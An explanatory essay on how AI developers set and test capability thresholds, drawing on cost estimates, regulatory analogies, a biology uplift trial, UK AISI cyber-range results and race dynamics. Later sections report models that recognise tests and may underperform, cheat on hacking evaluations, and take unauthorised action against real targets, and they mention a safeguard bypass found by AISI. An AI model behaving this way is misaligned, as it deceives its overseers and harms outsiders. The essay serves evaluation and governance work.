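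Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of the inputs behind that 1.5% are guesses. They chose the success rates, the volumes of attack and the effect of restricting access, and adjusted the starting figures for each type of attack until the total was $500 billion. Even so, the conclusion that public access would cross the $1 billion line is fairly robust. At the bottom of the range for the cost of cybercrime, public access would still add nearly $14 billion in harm. At the central figure, the estimate of added harm would have to be almost 70 times too high for the conclusion to fail.

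The $1 billion threshold is harder to defend. It comes from a California law about single incidents, while the $68 billion is a yearly total made up largely of small frauds. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion figure only as a rough marker. A rise of $1 billion would be 0.2% of what cybercrime already costs, and no public body has decided that such a rise is intolerable. The calculation therefore lacks the decision that Koessler's method requires first.

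Perhaps for that reason, the threshold that Anterola and colleagues finally recommend doesn't depend on the money. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed amount of computation. No model managed this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then did it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues argue that a change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than any particular percentage. They may be right, but this clear change in ability could lie well above or well below the point at which the risk becomes intolerable.

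### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues see poor risk estimates as a reason to act early. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds and distinguish three sizes of increase in risk. A detectable increase, which a careful test can pick up, should lead to more testing and more work on safeguards. It shouldn't count as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason to run insensitive tests. A severe increase is the one everybody wants to avoid, such as when a model lifts a novice to the level of a human expert. Raman and colleagues would set the threshold between these, at a "substantial" increase, to leave a margin of safety before "severe".

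The margin has to cover errors in the estimates, abilities that testers failed to bring out, and safeguards that fail. For some risks, Raman and colleagues would ignore safeguards altogether when setting the threshold, because in early 2025 users could get round nearly all of them with clever prompts or further training. OpenAI's test results for Astra suggest that this argument is now weaker for models that stay on the developer's computers, but it still fully applies to open-weight models. Raman and colleagues would set the threshold for open-weight models well below expert level, for example halfway between a novice and an expert. They also expect retraining to become cheaper and easier, so a margin that is wide enough today may be too narrow in a few years.

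They propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk.

| Risk | The model crosses the threshold if it ... |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyberattacks | can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes kinds of target that were previously unaffected |
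| Autonomy | does open-ended work that is critical to improving AI models, can copy itself or escape, could serve as the basis of offensive autonomous weapons, or substantially speeds up research in sensitive fields |
| Persuasion and manipulation | outdoes existing techniques for extracting sensitive information or cloning identities, or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm |
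| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
| Toxic content | complies with requests for illegal content, or has a strong link to large-scale violence or violations of human rights |
| Discrimination | is more biased than accepted industry standards allow and produces substantially unequal results |
| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace many jobs without adequate measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to live |

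Some entries would require only closer management of the risk, not a halt. The entries also differ in how usable they are. A developer can test before release whether a model helps with weapons, but not whether the unemployed will have a basic income, which depends on governments. Raman and colleagues want regulators and developers to add likelihoods to the table. They offer template sentences, such as one about a model that speeds up AI development by "y%" and raises the likelihood of losing control by "z%", but leave others to supply the numbers.

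Such a sentence can be hard to turn into a test, as the deception entry shows. Methods for detecting deception directly are immature, so Raman and colleagues suggest measuring how often a model can tell a test from real use. Guessing would be right half the time, and they would treat 60% accuracy as intolerable unless there were strong evidence that the model shared its developers' aims. They have little confidence in this figure, because a model that recognised the test could hide this by answering at random and scoring about 50%.

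Their weapons case study is the most precise part. Testers give one group of volunteers the internet and another group the internet and the model, and experts then rate both groups' plans. For any stage of an attack, the model crosses the threshold if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it raises the estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points;
- it raises the accuracy, completeness or other key quality of the plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale;
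- it takes novices at least halfway to expert level, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

Raman and colleagues compare the 25 points to a "yellow line" that Anthropic was using for accuracy at the time, but they do not derive the figure from a tolerated amount of risk. In the worked example, a model that raised only planning success by 25 points would use up half of the invented allowance with 20 attempts a year and reach five times the allowance with 200. If the model instead raised the chance that a whole attack succeeds by 25 points, 20 attempts would lead to five additional attacks a year, which is 50,000 times the allowance. A figure of 25 points may therefore be prudent for one stage but would be far too lax for an entire attack, so anyone who borrows it should say which they mean.

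### How nuclear power, aviation and medical devices do it

Older industries have stated tolerable risks for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year, and consider a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between those figures, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

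The Dutch nuclear industry is stricter about large accidents. For an accident that kills $10 \times N$ people, the yearly probability may not exceed

$$\frac{10^{-5}}{N^2}.$$

A threshold can allow a one-in-100,000 chance of ten deaths, a one-in-10-million chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,000 deaths. Under this rule, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely. A developer could use this kind of rule if it feared one engineered epidemic more than many small incidents that together killed as many people.

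The American regulator of medical devices combines the likelihood that a device malfunctions, the likelihood that a malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed. If a device failed once in 1,000 uses, one failure in 100 caused injury, and a million patients each used it once, ten of them would be hurt. A developer might think about bad advice from a model with many users in a similar way. The method is less useful for deliberate attacks, where the danger comes from a few users who are trying to make the safeguards fail.

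Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many set the same limit on the risk to one individual, one in a million a year, but they agree far less about large disasters. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, so a developer could find a precedent to suit almost any model. If the attack in the worked example killed 1,000 people, the one-in-10,000 allowance would exceed all of these limits. British authorities call that level of risk unacceptable for accidents this large in transporting dangerous substances.

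Even if the industries agreed, a developer could not adopt their methods unchanged. An aircraft maker can test parts until they fail and draw on records from a vast number of flights. A model might also find a way around its tests, which an aircraft part cannot do. American nuclear regulators calculate the risk to people within one mile of a plant and within 50 miles, but an attack planned with a model's help could happen anywhere. Regulators can also ground an aircraft, shut a reactor or recall a device after a fault is found, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

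American nuclear regulation offers one precedent that carries over well to AI. The regulator uses its overall safety goals to decide whether to impose new requirements on power plants in general, and plant operators follow those requirements. Koessler and colleagues propose the same division for AI, in which the tolerable risk would shape the capability thresholds and the developer would apply those thresholds to each model.

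### Who should decide

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to define tolerable risks, because the harm would fall on the public. They would have companies define them only until regulators take over. Raman and colleagues add that people's tolerance depends on where they live. A rich country can repair infrastructure damage that would be a catastrophe for a poor one, and a group with a history of bad treatment may lose trust in public institutions over errors that others would forgive. They want affected communities and experts from outside AI involved, as well as governments and companies.

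In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about 27 safety measures. One measure combined a threshold set by a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, with preparations to halt development and deployment at once if a model breached it. Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that this would effectively reduce risk, depending on whether the question concerned critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons or discrimination. Raman and colleagues report this as agreement that third parties need to set thresholds, which is a broader claim than the survey supports. Uuk and colleagues expressly warn against reading the percentages as support for adopting a measure, and they did not ask the experts to compare third-party thresholds with a company's own.

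The survey has other limitations. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 took part, and only six of those worked in industry. Participants were instructed to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Voluntary thresholds lack these conditions. Some other measures also did better than thresholds under the same assumptions. Between 62% and 87% thought that outside audits before release would work, and 70% to 91% thought the same of reporting incidents and sharing security information. The 97% reported as considering thresholds technically feasible are simply those who did not tick a box marked "not feasible".

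A better argument for giving public authorities a role is that deciding how much risk people should bear for the sake of a new technology is a political choice, and a company that will profit from the answer shouldn't make it alone. How a model's abilities translate into risk is a technical matter, and the developer holds much of the evidence. A regulator could therefore set the tolerable risk and leave developers to propose the capability thresholds. It would still need enough expertise to check their reasoning, and Koessler and colleagues think it might have to produce its own risk estimates.

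### False precision and benefits

A critic could say that this arithmetic makes guesswork look respectable. The worked example supports that criticism, since one unknown changed the tolerable rise in planning success from five points to no limit. Nobody should believe a company that says its model is safe to release because it adds a risk of 0.93 in 10,000.

However, a threshold set without a calculation, such as "meaningful assistance" to novices, also allows some risk, and nobody can check whether that risk is reasonable if the developer never estimates it. A calculation at least shows which assumptions the answer depends on. In the example, a developer would learn from it to ask governments about the number of attempts before spending more on measuring planning success to the nearest point. The developer can also use the calculation to choose a margin of safety. If 200 attempts a year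 is plausible, it can set its threshold at five points and relax it when better evidence arrives.

If the true number is 20, however, a developer using the cautious five-point threshold would restrict models that it could have released safely, and people would miss out on any benefits those models would have brought. Raman and colleagues write that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but they also want regulators to explain how to weigh substantial risks against substantial benefits before the risk becomes intolerable. Koessler and colleagues take a similar position. They think benefits should count when somebody sets the threshold, so that a very useful technology gets a higher one. Benefits should not count again when a model reaches the threshold, because by then the developer has a product to sell and a strong incentive to overestimate them.

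The benefits are harder to measure. International shipping regulators decided how much benefit should outweigh one expected death by looking at aviation, where they used airlines' revenue to measure what flying is worth to society. The same method applied to AI would miss many benefits, such as scientific advances that never show up in a developer's sales. It would also count revenue that a developer took from a rival as a gain to society.

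Some benefits are easier to compare because they reduce the same harm the model increases. A model that finds flaws in software can help the people who repair them. Anterola and colleagues left this benefit out of their main estimate, then checked how much it might matter. If better defences cancelled three quarters of the added harm from common frauds and simple malware, the total would fall from $68 billion to $31 billion a year. If they cancelled all of it, more skilled attackers would still account for about $18 billion a year.

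Raman and colleagues suggest drawing a firm line earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because companies can often repair software within days, while physical defences against an epidemic are slower and more expensive to build. A developer could use the same reasoning to defend a looser threshold for hacking, provided that, before testing the model, it published the defensive benefit it was counting on.

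## How to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold

Once a developer has set a threshold, such as a rise of 25 points in novices' success at planning an attack, it has to find out whether a new model reaches it. Testers usually start with cheap automated tests and move on to slower, more realistic ones if the results worry them. Every kind of test can miss an ability that a determined user would later find, and some can make a model look more dangerous than it is. People therefore have to judge whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold.

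### Benchmarks, experts, simulations and volunteers

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can score. Developers can run one quickly on every version of a model and compare the scores. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on such scores in their frameworks, unlike most other companies. Raman and colleagues propose using benchmarks as a first screen and passing a model on to human experts if its score suggests that it could be dangerous. This works only if a low score reliably means low ability. A capable model may still score badly because the questions were unclear, or because the testers gave it too little time or none of the tools that a real user would connect to it.

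In expert red-teaming, specialists work with a model at length and try to get dangerous help from it. They can follow up on a partly correct answer and use sensitive details that don't belong in a public benchmark. Raman and colleagues recommend giving the specialists a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The specialists should also try retraining it and connecting it to other software, especially if the developer plans to let customers do the same.

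The result still depends on what the specialists think to try. In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI assistant that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined them with another technique, and the attack worked about half the time. If the team had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported the flaws as harmless. This was a test of a product's security, but testers can underestimate a model's dangerous abilities in the same way.

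In a simulated task, testers might build a copy of a company's network and tell the model to break in, which shows whether it can follow a plan over dozens of steps and recover from its mistakes. Omissions from the simulation can bias the result in either direction. A network without a security team is easier to attack than a real one, while a model cut off from the internet lacks help that a real attacker would have. A simulation also can't show whether a beginner in a biology laboratory would contaminate the cells.

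Uplift is how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model than without it. Only a trial with human participants measures it directly. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they can understate the danger if the volunteers have less motivation or less practice with AI than an attacker. They are also of little use for assessing models that can do most of the task without a skilled user.

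A committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, then has to weigh all this. Its members can consider results that no formula would combine well, such as when a model answers virology questions better than experts but doesn't seem to help beginners in a laboratory. They may also have to decide quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced its preliminary verdict on Astra's hacking abilities the day after reaching it. The evaluations had taken place "over the past few days", which was too little time for a trial with volunteers.

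### Why developers write that they "cannot rule out" a capability

A single success shows that a model can do something, but a model that fails might still succeed on another attempt or under different conditions.

Suppose that testers run a simulated attack ten times and the model fails every time. If its true chance of success is $p$, the chance of ten failures in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. This stays above 5% until

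$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

A model that fails a task ten times in a row could still have a success rate of about one in four. Even a low success rate matters, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, testers would need to see about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a defect that affects every run. One example is an April 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that involves industrial control systems. But the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result showed little about its skill with the industrial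 systems. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

Test results also depend on how much computation a model is allowed. AISI allows a model only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on its shorter hacking tasks, so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI acknowledges that this limit leads it to understate what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

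To place a model below a threshold, a developer has to argue that no reasonable effort would bring out the dangerous ability. In November 2024 AISI published a template for this "inability" argument about hacking. The argument was fairly easy to make when models failed even simple tasks, but it becomes much harder once a model passes all the easy tests and some of the difficult ones.

This is how developers came to write that they "cannot rule out" a level, as OpenAI did with Astra. The phrase puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, which is sensible when a test gives only a lower bound. But it is also vague, because a company could use it whether it thinks the chance that the model has the ability is 2% or 60%. To judge how worried to be, outsiders would need the company's own estimate, even a rough one.

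### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Several developers' biological thresholds concern people with only basic training, so the most direct test is to give such people a model and a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They tried to produce a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells and that isn't known to cause disease.

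An independent statistician assigned the participants at random. Seventy-six could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI beforehand, but nobody received a protocol or a list of the right materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

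The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3%), and a larger share completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

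These effects are modest for models that were beating experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often proposed incorrect sequences and materials. Participants using the models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

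The trial may still understate the danger. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, which suggests that they were not using it fully, although heavier users did no better at growing cells. Newer models and tools may also make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In other respects the participants' task was easier than an attacker's. They did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, so the trial didn't test whether AI would help with those steps.

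The trial's biggest problem is that so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety.

### The average and the upper end of the range

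A confidence interval shows how much the small numbers matter. With $p_1 = 4/77$ for the group with AI and $p_2 = 5/76$ for the group without it, the difference in percentage points and its approximate 95% interval are

$$100\left[(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{77} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{76}}\right] = -1.38 \pm 7.46.$$

The interval runs from about −8.8 to +6.1 points. This simple formula is rough when so few people succeed. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small numbers, gives about −10 to +7. On either calculation, the trial is compatible both with AI slightly hindering novices and with AI doubling their success rate.

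Suppose a developer had set its threshold at a rise of 5 points. The average effect is −1.4 points, so the models are below the threshold when judged by the average. But the upper end of the interval is +6.1 points, so a developer that had to show the effect was below 5 points would have failed.

Raman and colleagues write that developers may aim to show that either the average or the upper end of the interval is below the threshold, depending on the statistical approach and the design of the assessment. In a footnote, they add that the developer should carry out a larger study if the interval overlaps the threshold. By that standard, Hong's trial leaves open whether a 5-point threshold has been crossed.

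Ruling out a difference of more than 5 points would take a much larger study. If both groups really succeeded 6% of the time, each would need about 175 people for the upper end of a typical confidence interval to fall to 5 points. An 80% chance of getting below 5 would require about 350 in each group, or 700 people working in a laboratory for eight weeks. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, and a frontier model usually loses its lead much sooner. A developer that waited for this kind of evidence before each release would usually be testing models that its rivals had already overtaken.

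Raman and colleagues set their own threshold for weapons at 25 points. For the whole sequence of tasks, the models are far below it by either rule, but the threshold applies to each stage of an attack separately. The rise for growing cells, which may count as a stage, was 13.6 points, with an interval from about −1.7 to +28.8. The average is again below the threshold and the upper end is above it.

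The upper-end rule is better suited to dangers this severe. It gives developers a reason to run a large trial, because uncertainty counts against them. Under the average rule, a developer can pass by luck with a small, noisy trial and gains nothing by measuring more precisely. However, under the upper-end rule a harmless model can fail merely because the trial was small.

### The UK's simulated attacks in 2026

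Evidence about hacking arrives much faster because a model can attack a simulated network without any volunteers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023. The 32-step attack in Anterola and colleagues' recommended threshold takes place on "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, the designers have planted weaknesses for it to find, and AISI points out that nobody defends the network or reacts to alarms.

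The table shows AISI's results since April 2026, when a model first completed that attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the first result for GPT-5.5, which AISI later revised upwards. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the December figures.

| AISI's report | Simulated network | Model | Attacks completed |
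|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
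| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The spring results are too imprecise to establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, but they show that both could carry out an attack that no earlier model had completed. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and six successes with a rate from about 31% to 83%.

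AISI also had to keep revising its estimate of how fast models were improving at hacking. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. AISI could not say by how much, because a test can't show the limit of a model's ability once the model gets nearly everything right. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time.

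AISI built Zero Energy to be harder. It imitates the network of a company doing secret commercial research, with stronger defences and no planted route in. Designing, building and securing it took five months. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a typical run by that model took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens. This is about 29 times the token limit on AISI's shorter tasks, so a tester who had kept to that limit would almost certainly have recorded only failures.

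It is less clear whether the Astra models could do this to a real company. They ran without their usual safeguards, and an error in the set-up let them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block, although they had no passwords. The network was small, had automated defences but no security staff, and lacked a standard Windows protection. However, AISI expects that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That floor applies to the models' ability in this kind of network, though, and a security team might still have stopped them.

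Independent tests suggest that this last caveat matters. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion is meant in its usual hacking sense of staying undetected, Astra improved least at the skill that is tested least on a network without a security team.

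Irregular also found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Yet OpenAI judged that Astra met its definition of a Critical model, which refers to hardened targets. AISI said that the models' behaviour in Zero Energy supported OpenAI's judgement, according to the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (cursdeguvernare.ro). The evaluators used different tests, so all of them may be right. "Hardened" also has no agreed measure, so evaluators can disagree about which targets qualify. A developer could remove much of the doubt by naming in advance the kinds of system, and the defences on them, that it will count as hardened.

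The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was similarly cautious. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A developer's threshold decision can also go out of date if it depends on a test from six months ago.

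### Models that recognise a test

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave well only while it expects people to be watching. Recognising a test may not be difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name and inferred who its human operator was, although AISI had taken some precautions to prevent this. The experiment did not show that the agent would use this knowledge to mislead anyone.

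A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem when testing whether it would do harm without instructions than when testing what it can do. If a model attacks an outside target in a simulation, the testers learn that it can and sometimes will, although it may have recognised that the target was not real. If it behaves perfectly, they can't tell whether it is safe or has only detected the test. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, a more informative result than finding no attacks would have been.

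Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Testers who look only at the final score may credit a model with solving a problem that it bypassed. To catch this, they have to read records of what the model did, which is slow when a single run lasts hours. Even then, it can be debatable whether a shortcut is cheating or a sign of hacking skill, since much of hacking is finding unintended ways in.

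Realistic testing can also be dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation. It ran the Zero Energy test without internet access, which protects outsiders but makes the test less like a real attack.

### What outsiders have been able to check

A developer has the best access to its model and the strongest interest in a favourable result, so it matters who else can run the tests. By early 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, later renamed CAISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

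Evaluators have gained deeper access since then. CAISI received ChatGPT Agent early enough to study how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. By July 2026 AISI was testing the monitors that AI companies use internally to catch misbehaviour by their models. For Zero Energy it had versions of the Astra models without the safeguards against hacking. That access is essential for testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a refusal by the public version would not have shown whether the model was able to hack.

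Outside testers may still not get to check the version the public receives. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its researchers took six hours to develop a method that got round them on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the new safeguards worked.

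The Zero Energy results also came too late to inform OpenAI's release of Astra. AISI published them on 1 December, three months after OpenAI had declared the model Critical and begun releasing it, though they were still useful as a check on that declaration. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it plans to test other companies' models. Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to examine in one respect, since anyone can download them without the developer's permission. AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

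Compulsory audits, or assessors who work inside the companies, could give outsiders earlier and more reliable access. Outsiders would still need a way to get from test results to a decision. A safety case provides one by setting out the developer's argument that a model is safe, with evidence for each step. AISI has published templates and examples for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards will prevent its misuse.

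Suppose a developer cited Hong's trial to claim that its new model would give novices no substantial help in making a weapon. In a safety case, the developer would have to explain why a result from mid-2025 models applied to the new one, why more practice with AI would not have changed the result, and why the model wouldn't help people obtain materials. The trial's results don't establish any of these points. A reviewer would quickly see those gaps in a safety case, but could miss them if the developer reported only that 5.2% of participants succeeded with AI and 6.6% without it.

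Raman and colleagues favor safety cases because they require the developer to show that a model is safe, instead of waiting for others to discover that it isn't. They hope developers will release models in phases, with a safety case for each phase. They concede that it is hard to show that a general-purpose model is safe, because its abilities can combine in unexpected ways. A developer that writes its own safety case also chooses what evidence to include, so the reviewer needs to be able to ask for more.

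Some of that evidence has to remain secret. A detailed report of how a model helps with each step in making a pathogen would help people who want to make one. Even though Hong and colleagues used a safe virus in their trial, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing it before authorising publication. But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and the public can't tell why a company is withholding evidence.

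Raman and colleagues want developers to report the limitations and uncertainty of every safety evaluation, including to regulators or internal review boards. Much of that information is safe to publish. For Zero Energy, AISI disclosed how many runs it made, what they cost, which protections were missing and what it had set up wrongly, so readers could judge the test without learning how to repeat the attack. A developer could publish similar details about its biological tests, including the number of participants, how long they had, which safeguards were off and the confidence interval around the result.

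## Why competition could push a developer past its own threshold

Suppose a developer tests a new model honestly, finds that it has crossed a threshold, and can't make it safe enough in time for the planned launch. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer should hold the model back. According to the argument from competition, it may well release the model anyway, even if its leaders would prefer to wait.

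### The argument

Developers benefit from being early because customers move to the most capable models, and a company in the lead also finds it easier to recruit researchers and raise capital. In June 2026 the Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just filed preliminary applications to list their shares. A company seeking to list its shares has a particular reason not to tell investors that it will withhold its best model.

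If the developer holds back, its rivals collect these rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Longer delays lead to larger losses, so the pressure to release is greatest for the models that thresholds are supposed to stop. When the lead changes every seven weeks or so, a developer that spends two extra weeks on better filters may lose little. But a developer that doesn't know how to make its model safe could miss several rounds of releases, and by then its customers may have built their own products on a rival's model.

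The developer keeps the revenue from a release, but most of any harm would fall on other people. Economists call this a market failure. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

A developer judges its own compliance and can amend its framework, so it can give in to competitive pressure without openly breaking its commitments. It can interpret an ambiguous test result in its own favor, or conclude that its safeguards are good enough. Some frameworks already let a developer relax its requirements once a rival has released a comparable model. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer made any of these decisions honestly.

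A developer that holds back therefore gives up a lot and can't stop its rivals from going ahead. Some AI company leaders describe their position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

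Not everyone believes the companies. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told reporters that the companies' talk of slowing down sounded like marketing before a share sale. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who models AI competition, suggests that a company may support rules for the whole industry because they would relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety, which is in its own interest as well as the public's. The argument from competition holds whichever explanation is right, since a developer that never wanted restraint would release a model that crossed its threshold even more readily.

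### A game with two developers

A small game with invented numbers shows how competition could push a developer past its own threshold. Two developers, A and B, each have a model over its threshold and must either hold it or release it. The table gives their earnings, with A's first.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 1, 7 |
| **A releases** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

Each release also causes an expected harm of 5. The developer that made the release bears a share $k$ of it, through lawsuits, lost trust or damage to its own business, and outsiders bear the rest. If B holds, A can raise its earnings from 4 to 7 by releasing. If B releases, A can raise them from 1 to 4. Releasing therefore gains A 3 whatever B does, and costs it $5k$, so it pays as long as

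$$3 > 5k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k < 0.6.$$

Suppose that $k$ is 0.2. Each release then costs the developer 1 and outsiders 4.

| Outcome | A | B | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Only A releases | 6 | 1 | −4 | 3 |
| Both release | 3 | 3 | −8 | −2 |

Both developers release, and each ends up with 3 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Together the developers lose 2, while outsiders, who had no say, lose 8.

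Making developers bear more of the harm doesn't help until their share reaches 0.6. At a share of 0.5, both still release, and each earns 1.5. At 0.7, a developer that releases alone gets 3.5, less than the 4 it would get if both held back, so holding back becomes the better choice. Real companies differ, so a real industry would probably change more gradually.

The game leaves out what customers gain from a new model. If that gain were worth more than 5 per release, society might be better off with the releases, and the threshold would arguably be too strict. The game applies to cases where the threshold is right and the developer crosses it anyway.

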